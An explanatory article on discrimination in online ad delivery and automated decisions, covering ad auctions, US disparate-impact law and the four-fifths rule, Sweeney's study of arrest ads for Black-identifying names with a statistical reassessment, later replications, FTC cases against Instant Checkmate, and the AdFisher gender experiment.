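# Discrimination in online advertising and automated decisions: the studies and arguments from Sweeney (2013) to Noble (2018)

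## How an online ad reaches a person, and what counts as discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated decision system disadvantages people because of their race, sex or another legally protected trait, or applies a rule that disadvantages one group more than others without good reason. An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or selects people, or determines what they see, with little or no human judgement in each case. Employers use these systems to screen job applications, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and online platforms use them to choose which ads each person sees.

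An early and influential study, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2013), reported that Google searches for first names given mostly to Black babies brought up more ads suggesting an arrest than searches for names given mostly to white babies. Over the next five years, researchers, journalists and authors looked at job ads, Facebook's advertising tools, the scoring of teachers, criminal risk scores and search results. Readers need to know how platforms sell ad space to follow the cases about ads, and the legal meaning of discrimination matters in all the cases.

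### From the advertiser's order to the screen

A newspaper prints the same ad for every reader, but a web page can leave an ad space empty until someone visits, and a platform then picks an ad for that visitor.

Sweeney described how this worked at Google around 2013. An advertiser gave Google the search terms that should trigger the ad, one or more versions of the text, and a bid, which was the amount it would pay for each click. When somebody typed a matching search, Google ran an instant auction among the advertisers who had bid on those terms. It usually put the highest bidder's ad first, but it could also decline to show any ad. The advertiser paid only for clicks, and Google split that money with the website that hosted the ad. If the advertiser had supplied several texts, Google could also learn from clicks which one to favour.

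On Facebook, which Meta owns, the advertiser leaves more of the work to the platform. Suppose a hospital wants to recruit nurses. It writes the ad, chooses a picture and describes an audience, say all adults within thirty miles. It also sets a bid strategy, a goal such as clicks, and a budget, according to *Bidding*, Meta's guide for software developers. The hospital doesn't have to set a price for each person. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain that Meta generally bids on the advertiser's behalf, user by user, and does not report the individual bids or costs.

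Each time a Facebook user scrolls to a free slot, Meta holds an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user. Imana and colleagues give the rule in simplified form, citing the outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance with a legal settlement:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click the ad or take another action the advertiser wants. The ad quality score is an estimate of the overall quality of the ad's text and image. The ad with the highest total value wins the slot, and its appearance there counts as one impression. The same person can see an ad many times, so an ad with 10,000 impressions may have reached far fewer than 10,000 people.

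Multiplying the bid by the action rate estimates how much an impression is worth to the platform. If an advertiser pays $2 for a click and three viewers in a hundred click, an impression is worth six cents on average. A higher bid on an ad that few people click may be worth less. Google ranks the ads it places on other companies' websites by a similar mix of bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

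### One auction, two users

Suppose a warehouse now competes with the hospital. Both advertisers choose the same audience, which includes two users, Anna and Ben. Both bid $2 a click, and both ads have a quality score worth one cent. The platform predicts how likely each user is to click from their past behaviour and that of people like them. It gives Anna a 3% probability of clicking the hospital's ad and a 1% probability of clicking the warehouse's. For Ben, the two probabilities are reversed.

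| User | Hospital ad | Warehouse ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $2 × 0.03 + $0.01 = $0.07 | $2 × 0.01 + $0.01 = $0.03 | Hospital |
| Ben | $2 × 0.01 + $0.01 = $0.03 | $2 × 0.03 + $0.01 = $0.07 | Warehouse |

Anna sees the hospital's nursing job and Ben sees the warehouse job, though neither employer asked for this. To win Ben's ad slot, the hospital would have to bid more than $6 a click, three times what it pays to reach Anna.

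A smaller gap in the predictions could produce the same result. If the platform put Ben's chance of clicking at 1.1% for the warehouse and 1% for the hospital, the totals would be 3.2 cents and 3 cents, and Ben would still see only the warehouse's ad. Because each auction has a single winner, a slight difference in predicted interest can lead two people to see entirely different ads. Real auctions involve many more ads, and budgets run out, so the split is seldom total. But if the predictions for thousands of women resemble Anna's and those for thousands of men resemble Ben's, the hospital's ad will reach mostly women, even though its target audience was half men.

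That outcome is a delivery skew, which is a difference in make-up between the people who saw an ad and those who could have seen it or who saw a comparable ad. Ad targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, and ad delivery is the platform's choice of who, among those people, does see it. The hospital's targeting was neutral, and the skew arose in delivery. Clicks are one possible cause of a skew, but it can also arise when rival advertisers pay more for women's attention than for men's.

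The predictions can also reinforce themselves. If Ben never sees a nursing ad, he never clicks on one, and the platform gathers no evidence that he might have. Researchers call this a feedback loop, because the system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

### What the law means by discrimination

A skew is a measured difference, which may or may not amount to discrimination. US law defines discrimination in two main ways. Both apply to protected groups, which are groups the law forbids discriminating against because of a trait such as race or sex.

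Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. An employer who throws away women's applications does this, and so does one who tells a platform to hide a job ad from Black users.

Disparate impact is the unjustified unequal effect of a rule that does not mention the protected trait, whether or not anyone intended that effect. The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), gives a recent example in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. In 2021 it won a settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because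 of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

Whether a practice counts as discrimination under this definition depends largely on whether it is justified. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the person suing must first show that a particular hiring practice causes the unequal result. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Burrows adds that even a practice that passes this test can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists. So a strength test that excludes more women than men may be lawful for hiring firefighters but unlawful for hiring clerks.

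Disparate impact matters for software because software can separate groups through proxies, without any record of who belongs to them. A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode or a first name, that carries information about a protected trait. Deleting the "race" column from a database leaves the postcodes, which in a segregated city still carry a good deal of information about race. In the auction above, no one told the platform to consider sex, but Anna's and Ben's browsing habits could have been proxies for it.

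In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC accepted that the doctrine covers such tools and explained how existing law may apply when employers use artificial intelligence to select people. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact itself. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such claims low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to balance their hiring by race. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. This standard is much easier to meet than business necessity, including for a seller of hiring software.

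Burrows replies that the law protects workers of every race and sex, and that an employer with a job-related test need not fear it. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the worry about incentives, because a cautious employer might still adjust its numbers to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. For now the dispute is more about federal enforcement than the law itself, since the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and private and state-law claims survive, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes.

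### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC (2024) guidelines on employee selection, which date from 1978, offer a rule of thumb for how unequal results must be to count as an adverse impact. Federal agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate.

Say 200 men and 100 women apply to a firm, which hires 60 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold, so the firm should expect to be asked about the difference. If it had hired 24 women, the ratio would have been exactly 80% and the rule would not have flagged it.

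The guidelines allow exceptions both above and below the 80% threshold. If ten men and ten women apply and the firm hires three men and two women, the ratio is again 67%, but the gap is a single hire, which is too small to mean much. If a very large employer accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 90%, but agencies may still find adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 80% does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still justify the practice.

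The result of the 80% rule also depends on which outcome is compared. If 98% of one group and 95% of another pass a screening test, the ratio of the pass rates is 97%, well above the 80% threshold, but the second group fails two and a half times as often as the first. Anyone who extends the rule from hiring to ads or risk scores has to decide which of these comparisons describes the harm. Sweeney did extend it to ads, citing the 80% threshold in her paper on arrest ads.

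The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The EEOC's published plans for 2026 included withdrawing the guidelines that contain it. Final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's own test but leave the statute unchanged. Other federal agencies could still interpret and apply the guidelines as before, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan, quoted in National Law Review. Researchers can still use the ratio to describe a gap.

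### How to test for discrimination from outside

Unequal results are easy to find but hard to interpret. If a company hires fewer Black applicants, the applicants may have differed in ways the company saw but the researcher did not. An audit study avoids this problem by giving a system matched inputs that differ in only one trait and comparing the outputs.

Many later studies are modeled on an experiment that the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They sent four résumés in response to most ads, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a white-identifying name and the other a Black-identifying name. These are first names given far more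 often to babies of one group than of the other.

The economists took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the records, but many of the people asked did not identify them as Black, so the economists dropped both.

Résumés with white-identifying names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black-identifying names 6.45%, so the white names drew 50% more callbacks. The economists estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The economists suggested that busy recruiters may have stopped reading when they reached a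 Black name and so never saw the credentials.

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so differences between the applicants cannot explain the gap in callbacks. But employers might have read Lakisha as a sign of a poor family as well as of race. To test this, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the share of babies given that name whose mothers had finished high school. If class drove the result, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race. They received slightly fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the class explanation but does not rule it out, because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. The study also counted callbacks, not job offers, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers.

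The callback rate for Black names was 67% of the rate for white names, well below four-fifths. But the four-fifths rule applies to one employer's procedure at a time, and these rates pool many employers. 83% of the job ads produced no callbacks. About 8.4% of employers favoured the white names and 3.5% favoured the Black names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan called their method correspondence testing and used "audit study" only for experiments that send pairs of actors to interviews. Researchers who study algorithms use "audit" more loosely. Sweeney typed many of the names from their study into a search engine. Later teams bought pairs of ads with identical targeting, so any difference in who saw them had to come from delivery. In each case the researcher controls the input and sees the output, but can't see how the system gets from one to the other. A good audit can therefore show that a system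 treats two names or two ads differently, but may not show why.

In order of publication, the main works in the debate are:

- 2013: Latanya Sweeney, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, on names and ads suggesting an arrest.
- 2015: Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, on Google job ads and simulated male and female users.
- 2016: Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, *Machine Bias*, on the COMPAS criminal risk score.
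- 2016: Cathy O'Neil, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on harmful scoring systems, including those that rate teachers.
- 2016: Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr., *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, a ProPublica investigation of ad targeting.
- 2018: Safiya Noble, *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book on search engines and their portrayal of Black women and girls.
- 2019: Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, *Algorithmic Bias?*, on a science careers ad that reached more men than women.
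- 2019: Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, *Discrimination through Optimization*, on skew in Facebook's ad delivery.

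## Ads suggesting an arrest record: Sweeney's study of names

The study began with a search for Sweeney's own name. Adam Tanner, a colleague at Harvard, was in her office looking for one of her old papers and typed her name into a search engine. An ad appeared with the heading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" It led to Instant Checkmate, a company that sells reports compiled from public records such as addresses and criminal histories. Sweeney says she had no arrest record, and when she paid the fee, she found that the company had none for anyone else with her name. Tanner then searched for his own name, and the same company's ad offered background information about him without mentioning arrest. After hours of trying other names, he concluded that the arrest ads appeared for Black-sounding ones. Sweeney didn't believe him and tried to disprove it, but she couldn't.

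Sweeney's paper opens with nine names that she looked up in Instant Checkmate's database. Searches for three women called Latanya all produced ads suggesting an arrest, though the company had an arrest record for only one of them. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral ads, even though the company had arrest records for all three names. Searches for three called Kristen produced no Instant Checkmate ads, despite arrest records for two. Nine hand-picked names prove little about race, but they show that an ad suggesting an arrest could appear for a name with no arrest record, and that having a record was not enough to make one appear.

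### From first names to real people

Google let users click on an ad to learn why it had appeared. These ads appeared because the advertiser had bid on the exact first and last name in the search. Made-up names were therefore unlikely to trigger these ads, and Sweeney needed the names of real people whose first names signalled race.

Sweeney took 32 first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, eight for each combination of race and sex. Another 32 came from the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, who had used California birth records from 1961 to 2000. Three names were on both lists. She added Latanya and Latisha, for a total of 63.

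To find people with these names, she searched Google for each first name together with a degree, as in "Ebony PhD", and wrote down the full names in the first few pages of results. This gave her 1,002 names of professionals, and she collected another 1,182 names from PeekYou, a website that profiles people who are active online. Of the 2,184 full names, 835 had a Black-identifying first name and 1,349 a white-identifying one. She dropped "Diamond" because PeekYou confused it with other things. The list included Jill Biden, Dustin Hoffman, high-school athletes and a missing 11-year-old girl.

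Sweeney then checked the names against photographs, using pictures of 1,428 people. Of the 558 with Black-identifying names, 490 (88%) appeared to be Black. Of the 870 with white-identifying names, 831 (96%) appeared to be white. A few names were poor predictors. Only 10 of 21 Jamals and 9 of 18 Leroys appeared to be Black. Judging race from a photograph is imprecise, but the names as a whole predicted apparent race well enough for her study.

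### What the searches returned

Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, the news agency's website, where Google supplied the ads. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the results. The searches returned 5,337 ads, 84% of them on Reuters, and most came from companies selling public records.

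Instant Checkmate placed more ads than any other company. Its main rivals also sold criminal histories, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest" in its ads. It used 18 versions of its ad text on Reuters alone. In some, the company said only that it had located the person, while in others it asked whether the person had been in trouble with the police. Sweeney therefore mainly compared Instant Checkmate's ads with one another, measuring what share of those that appeared suggested an arrest. On google.com, she also counted ads with the word "criminal".

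| Site | First names | Names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting arrest | Share of ads | Share of names searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 835 | 488 | 291 | 60% | 35% |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 1,349 | 638 | 308 | 48% | 23% |
| Google | Black-identifying | 835 | 366 | 335 | 92% | 40% |
| Google | White-identifying | 1,349 | 66 | 53 | 80% | 4% |

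The study's best-known figure, that a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get an arrest ad, comes from the first two rows, where 60% divided by 48% is 1.25. (The unrounded shares give 24%.) The figure applies only to searches on Reuters that drew an Instant Checkmate ad.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, Sweeney used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those to expect if race made no difference. On Reuters, 599 of the 1,126 ads mentioned arrest, or 53.2%. At that rate the 488 ads for Black-identifying names would have included 259.6 arrest ads. She counted 291, which is 31.4 more. Since the totals are fixed, the other three counts (arrest ads for white-identifying names, and neutral ads for each group) must each be off by 31.4 as well. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

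31.4² × (1/259.6 + 1/339.4 + 1/228.4 + 1/298.6) = 14.32

If the 1,126 ads were independent and race made no difference, a value this high would turn up less than once in a thousand samples. The same calculation for google.com gives about 7.7, and a value that high would turn up less than once in a hundred samples under the same assumptions.

Sweeney also applied the four-fifths rule, counting a neutral ad as the favourable outcome, but for reference only, since these ads were not hiring decisions. On Reuters, the rates of neutral ads were 40% for Black-identifying names and 52% for white-identifying ones, a ratio of 77%. On google.com they were 8% and 20%, a ratio of 40%. Both ratios fall below the 80% threshold, and the Google result looks far worse. But the gap between the groups, before rounding, was about 11 percentage points on both sites. The ratio was lower on google.com because neutral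 ads were rare there for both groups. If she had divided the smaller share of arrest ads by the larger, the unrounded ratios would have been 81% and 88%, and neither site would have failed. The ratio is unreliable here, and the raw shares are more informative.

### How well the result holds up

Sweeney counts 544 arrest ads on Reuters in one part of the paper but 599 in her tables. The other 55 ads all used one text, which offered a "Background Check, Arrest Records, Phone, & Address." That text plainly mentions arrest, so the higher figure is correct, and she used it in the test.

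A more serious problem is that the chi-square test treats the 1,126 ads as independent, but they cluster by first name. Dustin, a white-identifying name, accounts for 47 ads, 38 of which mentioned arrest. If something about that name made arrest ads more likely, those 47 ads are closer to one independent observation than to 47.

Sweeney published her counts for each name, which allows a stricter check that weights every first name equally, however many ads it drew. The average share of arrest ads is then 59% for the 31 Black-identifying names and 47% for the 31 white-identifying ones. By a standard t-test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times. This is weaker than the original result but still good evidence of a difference.

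The gap came mostly from men's names, for which 68% of the ads for Black-identifying names mentioned arrest, against 49% for white-identifying names. For women's names the shares were 53% and 47%, a difference that could easily be chance. The name Latanya drew arrest ads in 8 cases out of 19, or 42%, below the average for white-identifying names. The gap was also larger among the people Sweeney had found through their degrees (63% against 47%) than among those from PeekYou (57% against 51%), and the PeekYou gap was not statistically significant. Splits made after the fact can mislead, so these results don't show that Black women or people without degrees were unaffected. But the overall figure may not apply equally to every Black-identifying name.

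Some names ran against the pattern. Dustin, a white-identifying name, drew arrest ads 81% of the time on Reuters, more than most Black-identifying names. Imani, a Black-identifying name, drew them only 25% of the time, though that figure is based on just eight ads. The figures for single names also changed between versions of the study. In the abstract of a workshop draft of *Racial Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) listed Anne among white-identifying names for which the word "arrest" appeared at most 9% of the time. In the January 2013 paper, 11 of the 16 Reuters ads for people called Anne included the word. The averages are more reliable than the single-name examples that most people remember.

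Sweeney's headline figures exclude names that drew no Instant Checkmate ad. When those names are included, as in the last column of the table, the gap on Reuters widens to 35% of Black-identifying names against 23% of white-identifying names. A Black-identifying name was therefore about one and a half times as likely to bring up an arrest ad on Reuters, and ten times as likely on google.com.

These figures may be closer to what people experienced, but they depend more on how Sweeney gathered the names, which she did unevenly. She collected extra white-identifying names, including 80 Katelyns, to test whether a person's prominence online affected the ads. On PeekYou's prominence scale, which goes up to 10, the white-identifying names averaged 6.5 and the Black-identifying names 4.4. Prominence does not seem to explain the whole difference in ads. Among people with a score of 5, 59% of the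 Black-identifying names and 25% of the white-identifying names drew an ad in her tally. At a score of 7, the shares were much closer, at 48% and 42%.

The google.com figure is harder to trust. For 13 white-identifying first names, among them Emily, Jack and Molly, covering 685 of the people on the list, Google showed no public-records ad from any company. Searches for the same people on Reuters returned many such ads, and every Black-identifying first name drew at least one on Google. Google may have treated the names this differently, or the difference may come partly from how Sweeney searched. She ran about 1,370 of the searches by hand and the rest with an automated tool, and did not report the results separately. If Google served fewer ads to automated searches, and she ran more of the white-identifying names that way, her method would explain part of the tenfold gap. This problem affects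 the Reuters comparison less, because that comparison covers only the wording of ads that did appear.

### Race or class

A first name can suggest a person's class and age as well as race. According to Fryer and Levitt, distinctively Black names emerged in the 1970s, a change they linked to the Black Power movement. Sweeney's study does not cover the many Black Americans whose names are also common among white people.

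Unlike Bertrand and Mullainathan, Sweeney did not test whether class explained her result. The gap appeared even in her sample of professionals with advanced degrees, so it did not arise simply because people with Black-identifying names had less education. But someone who searches for a name may know nothing about the person's degree. If searchers associate certain names with poverty, and poverty with crime, they might click on arrest ads more often for those names.

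The white-identifying names with the highest shares of arrest ads on Reuters were Dustin, Laurie and Cody, all close to 80%. One way to separate the effect of class from that of race would be to compare names like these with other white-identifying names, using data on the parents' income or schooling. Whether class or race explains the pattern, arrest ads appeared more often for people with Black-identifying names. The distinction matters more for explaining the pattern than for deciding whether those people had a grievance.

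### Who or what chose the words

Sweeney did not claim to know the cause. She suggested that the advertiser might have supplied different texts for different names, that the public might have clicked on them differently, or that Google's way of storing ads might have favoured some texts over others. Several of these causes could have combined.

The first possibility puts the responsibility mostly on Instant Checkmate. In a conference call in December 2012, its founders and their lawyer told Sweeney that the company gave Google the same texts for groups of last names and did not sort by first name. Even if this is true, it does not fully clear the company, because last names also carry information about race. *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2024) reproduces 2010 census figures showing that 53% of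 Americans called Jackson were Black, compared with 11% of those called Miller. If the company used harsher texts for some groups of last names, it could have created a racial gap without taking first names into account.

There is good evidence that Google's software had more than one ad text to choose from. Instant Checkmate ads appeared on both sites for 228 of the names, and for 186 of these the text differed between the sites. Sweeney could not see whether Instant Checkmate had supplied the same texts for Latisha as for Jill.

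The second possibility is that people's clicks led the software to show arrest ads more often for some names. As Sweeney describes it, Google at first gave an advertiser's texts equal weight, then gave more weight to those that drew more clicks, which benefited both the advertiser and Google.

A small difference in click rates can have a large effect under such a system. Suppose an advertiser supplies a neutral text and an arrest text, and the platform shows each 5,000 times in the first week on searches for Black-identifying names. If 1.2% of viewers click on the arrest text and 1% on the neutral one, the arrest text gets 60 clicks and the neutral one 50. The platform then divides each week's 10,000 showings in proportion to the previous week's clicks, so the arrest text gets 60/110 of them, or 55%, in the second week. Because it now has more showings as well as a higher click rate, its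 lead grows, and the ratio of arrest ads to neutral ads is multiplied by 1.2 each week.

| Week | Ratio of arrest ads to neutral ads | Share of arrest ads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.2⁵ = 2.5 | 71% |
| 11 | 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 | 86% |
| 21 | 1.2²⁰ = 38.3 | 97% |

If the click rates were reversed for white-identifying names, the arrest text would fall to 3% over the same 21 weeks. The choices of two viewers in a thousand would then have almost completely separated the ads shown for the two groups of names, even though the advertiser gave identical instructions for both. This feedback loop can occur without anyone considering race, except perhaps the people clicking.

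Google's formula was secret and surely more complicated. This explanation also has a practical problem, because the ads were tied to full names and few people search for any one private individual. If a name gets 100 searches a month and 1% of them lead to a click, that is one click a month, far too few to tell a 1% click rate from 1.2%. To learn a racial pattern, the software would have had to pool clicks from many names, and Sweeney could not find out whether it did. The gap she measured on Reuters, 60% against 48%, is also much smaller than the one in the example. It might reflect learning that had only just begun, or it might have a different cause.

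Caching is the weakest of the three explanations. Google keeps copies of ads on its servers to deliver them quickly, and it might show an ad more often if the text is already loaded. This gives no obvious reason for a racial pattern to start, and could at most prolong one that had started for another reason.

Both companies denied responsibility in statements to MIT Technology Review for its article *Racism is Poisoning Online Ad Delivery, Says Harvard Professor* (2013). Google replied that its advertising service "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers decide which keywords trigger their ads. Instant Checkmate stated that it had never engaged in racial profiling and had no technology to connect a name with a race. The pattern could exist even if both statements were true, because software can learn from clicks without either company knowing anyone's race. Google's answer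 also doesn't address the main issue, which was the disputed difference in the ads' text. Instant Checkmate chose the names to bid on, but Google's software helped choose which text appeared.

An outsider who searches for names and records the ads can't determine what caused the gap. To check whether it was already present in what the advertiser supplied or arose later, a researcher would need Instant Checkmate's list of ad texts and bids for each name, along with Google's record of showings and clicks. Sweeney saved many more search results from 30 websites before announcing her findings, because the ads could easily change afterward. More results of this kind would show how widespread the pattern was, but not its cause. Sweeney noted that by 25 March 2013 the ads no longer appeared on Reuters but still appeared on other sites.

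*Seeking fairness in ads* (Reuell, 2013) quotes Sweeney as saying that "online advertising is about discrimination", since nobody wants to show ads for fishing rods to mothers of newborns. The difficulty is deciding when such targeting begins to harm a whole group of people. She suggested that the platform calculate a "bias score" for sensitive ads while they run, and mark an ad down in the auction if its negative wording falls too heavily on one group. This would work whether the bias came from the advertiser or the public, but it would not stop misleading arrest ads that appeared equally often for all groups.

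### Buying ads on the same names

In 2019 the economists Lambrecht and Tucker ran the study that comes closest to a replication. They combined 62 of Sweeney's first names with 14 common last names and, after dropping three celebrities' names, ran a separate Google campaign for each of the remaining 865. Every campaign showed the same ad for federal government jobs. As advertisers, they had access to data that Sweeney did not, including the number of impressions and clicks and Google's rating of each campaign.

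After six weeks, Google still considered 22% of the campaigns on Black-identifying names eligible to run, against 11% of those on white-identifying names. Click rates did not explain the difference, averaging 0.53% for Black-identifying names and 0.56% for white-identifying names.

Lambrecht and Tucker found a better explanation in how often people searched for the names. Google has to show an ad enough times before it can rate the ad's quality, a delay known as the cold-start problem. Campaigns on white-identifying names averaged 88 impressions and those on Black-identifying names only 13, because each Black-identifying name is less common. By the end, Google had rated 95% of the first group and 74% of the second. The ratings were always low, since hardly anyone clicked, and a low rating usually ended the campaign. The ad therefore ran longer beside the rarer names. Once they accounted for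 search volume, race made no significant difference.

They illustrate the harm with a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people. If a platform must show a bad ad to 100 people in each group before dropping it, a third of the Black group will see the ad, compared with about 3% of the white group.

The 2019 campaigns show that a racial difference can arise on Google without biased clicks or a biased advertiser. It is less clear how much this explains Sweeney's findings from 2012. It could help to account for the higher number of public-records ads beside Black-identifying names. In her data, for example, ads for PeopleSmart, a competitor of Instant Checkmate, appeared for 41% of Black-identifying names and 29% of white-identifying ones. But Instant Checkmate's ads held the top position in about half of the Reuters searches that returned any ads, so Google had hardly rejected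 them as unpopular. Each 2019 campaign also had only one text, so the campaigns could not test how Google chooses between a neutral wording and one about arrest. An ad could be "eligible" without anybody seeing it. Some campaigns never had an impression, 108 of them on Black-identifying names and 16 on white-identifying ones. Without these, the gap narrows to 19% against 11%.

An appendix to the study bears more directly on Sweeney's finding. Google tells advertisers who else is competing for the same searches. On average, each public-records company that competed with the job ad got 18% of the impressions for Black-identifying names and 10% for white-identifying ones. These companies were therefore still more visible beside Black-identifying names seven years after the original searches. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the wording of the ads, so they could not tell whether the difference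 in arrest ads had also persisted. They also do not rule out that advertisers had deliberately targeted Black-identifying names.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Instant Checkmate

A person whose name drew one of these ads had little legal recourse. Sweeney explained that employment law would help only someone who had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the ad or the company's report. The advertiser could also claim that its ads were commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects. Courts first ask whether such speech is misleading, and an ad that suggests a person may have been arrested might be misleading if nobody of that name ever was. Sweeney left that question open, and she did not measure whether anyone had lost a job or an apartment because of an ad.

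By September 2014 Sweeney was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a workshop that month on the risks of big data, she and Jinyan Zang, a research fellow, presented new work on ads and the audiences of websites. According to Nextgov's *FTC Investigates 'Discrimination by Algorithm'* (2014), ads for arrest-record searches had appeared on the website of Omega Psi Phi, a historically Black fraternity. The site had also carried ads for credit cards that reviewers had criticised harshly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Wants Tools to Increase Transparency and Trust in Big Data*.

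In Sweeney's first study, the ads were about the person they named, and the searcher might be of any race. On the fraternity's site, however, the readers themselves were likely to be Black, and the site's subject could serve as a proxy for their race. A bad credit card offer can also cost its reader money directly.

In October Sweeney presented a comparison of the websites of the Miami Herald and its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald. According to the FTC's slides, the English site had more general shopping ads, and the Spanish site had more ads for phone service and fast food. The comparison was exploratory, with 60 ads from one site and 51 from the other. The FTC (2016) later published a report based on the September workshop to educate businesses about existing law and research.

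In April 2014 Instant Checkmate agreed to settle FTC charges under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs reports that employers, landlords and lenders use to judge people, and it paid a fine of $525,000. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Announces Settlement with Data Brokers for Alleged FCRA Violations* (2014), the FTC alleged that the company had sold such reports without taking reasonable steps to make sure that they were accurate or that buyers had a lawful reason to have them. The FTC said the company had not even required buyers to identify themselves or state their purpose. The settlement did not deal with the company's targeted advertising, AdExchanger noted.

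The case supports part of Sweeney's argument about harm. She had worried that an employer might look up an applicant and see one of the ads. According to the FTC, Instant Checkmate was marketing its reports to employers and landlords as a way to investigate applicants.

In September 2023, Instant Checkmate, a similar service called TruthFinder and three related companies agreed to pay $5.8 million over FTC charges that they had again promoted their reports for screening tenants and job applicants without following the Act. They also had to stop misrepresenting the reports' accuracy, according to *FTC Orders Data Brokers to Pay $5.8 million*. This time the search terms that trigger ads did matter. In a blog post for the FTC, Gressin warned that companies using keywords to promote their products for purposes covered by the Act must also meet its consumer protections. The concern was with keywords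 that attracted employers and landlords, and the charges she described did not involve the racial pattern in the ads.

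## Job ads shown more often to men

Sweeney studied ads that could harm the people they named. Job ads can instead harm a group that seldom sees them. Two teams later each found a career ad that reached more men than women. One team ran a randomised experiment on simulated users and could not identify the cause. The other bought a real ad on Facebook and concluded that the cause was probably price, because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

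### A thousand simulated job seekers

Google's Ad Settings page lets users see and edit what Google has recorded about them, including their gender. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) tested whether changing the gender on that page was enough to change the ads a user sees. They wrote a program called AdFisher, which opens copies of Firefox with no browsing history and uses each one to simulate a separate person.

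In the main experiment, in May 2014, AdFisher ran browsers in batches of ten. It randomly set half of each batch to female and half to male, then sent all ten browsers to the same 100 employment websites. Each browser then loaded the Times of India's website repeatedly and saved the text ads Google placed there. After 100 batches, AdFisher had collected 43,393 ads from 1,000 browsers. Because the supply of ads changes over time, the researchers compared browsers only with others in the same batch.

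Sweeney had to notice for herself that the word "arrest" distinguished the ads, whereas AdFisher looks for such differences automatically. It counted how often each browser received each ad, and used the counts from 900 browsers to train a program, called a classifier, to guess whether a browser was set to male or female. The classifier gives each ad a weight, positive if the ad suggests a female browser and negative if it suggests a male one. It multiplies each count by the ad's weight, adds the results, and guesses female if the total is positive and male if it is negative.

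AdFisher then tested the classifier on the other 100 browsers, and it classified 93% of them correctly. With hundreds of different ads, some pattern will separate any two groups by chance, but a classifier that relied on such a pattern should be right only about half the time on browsers it wasn't trained on.

AdFisher used a permutation test to measure how likely that accuracy was to arise by chance. It shuffled the male and female labels within each batch of test browsers and recalculated the classifier's accuracy, repeating this a million times. If the gender setting had no effect, the real labels would typically give about the same accuracy as the shuffled ones. Almost no shuffle did as well as the real labels, and the p-value was below 0.00005, even after a correction for running five experiments on gender. Unlike Sweeney's chi-square test, this test does not assume that the ads are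 independent.

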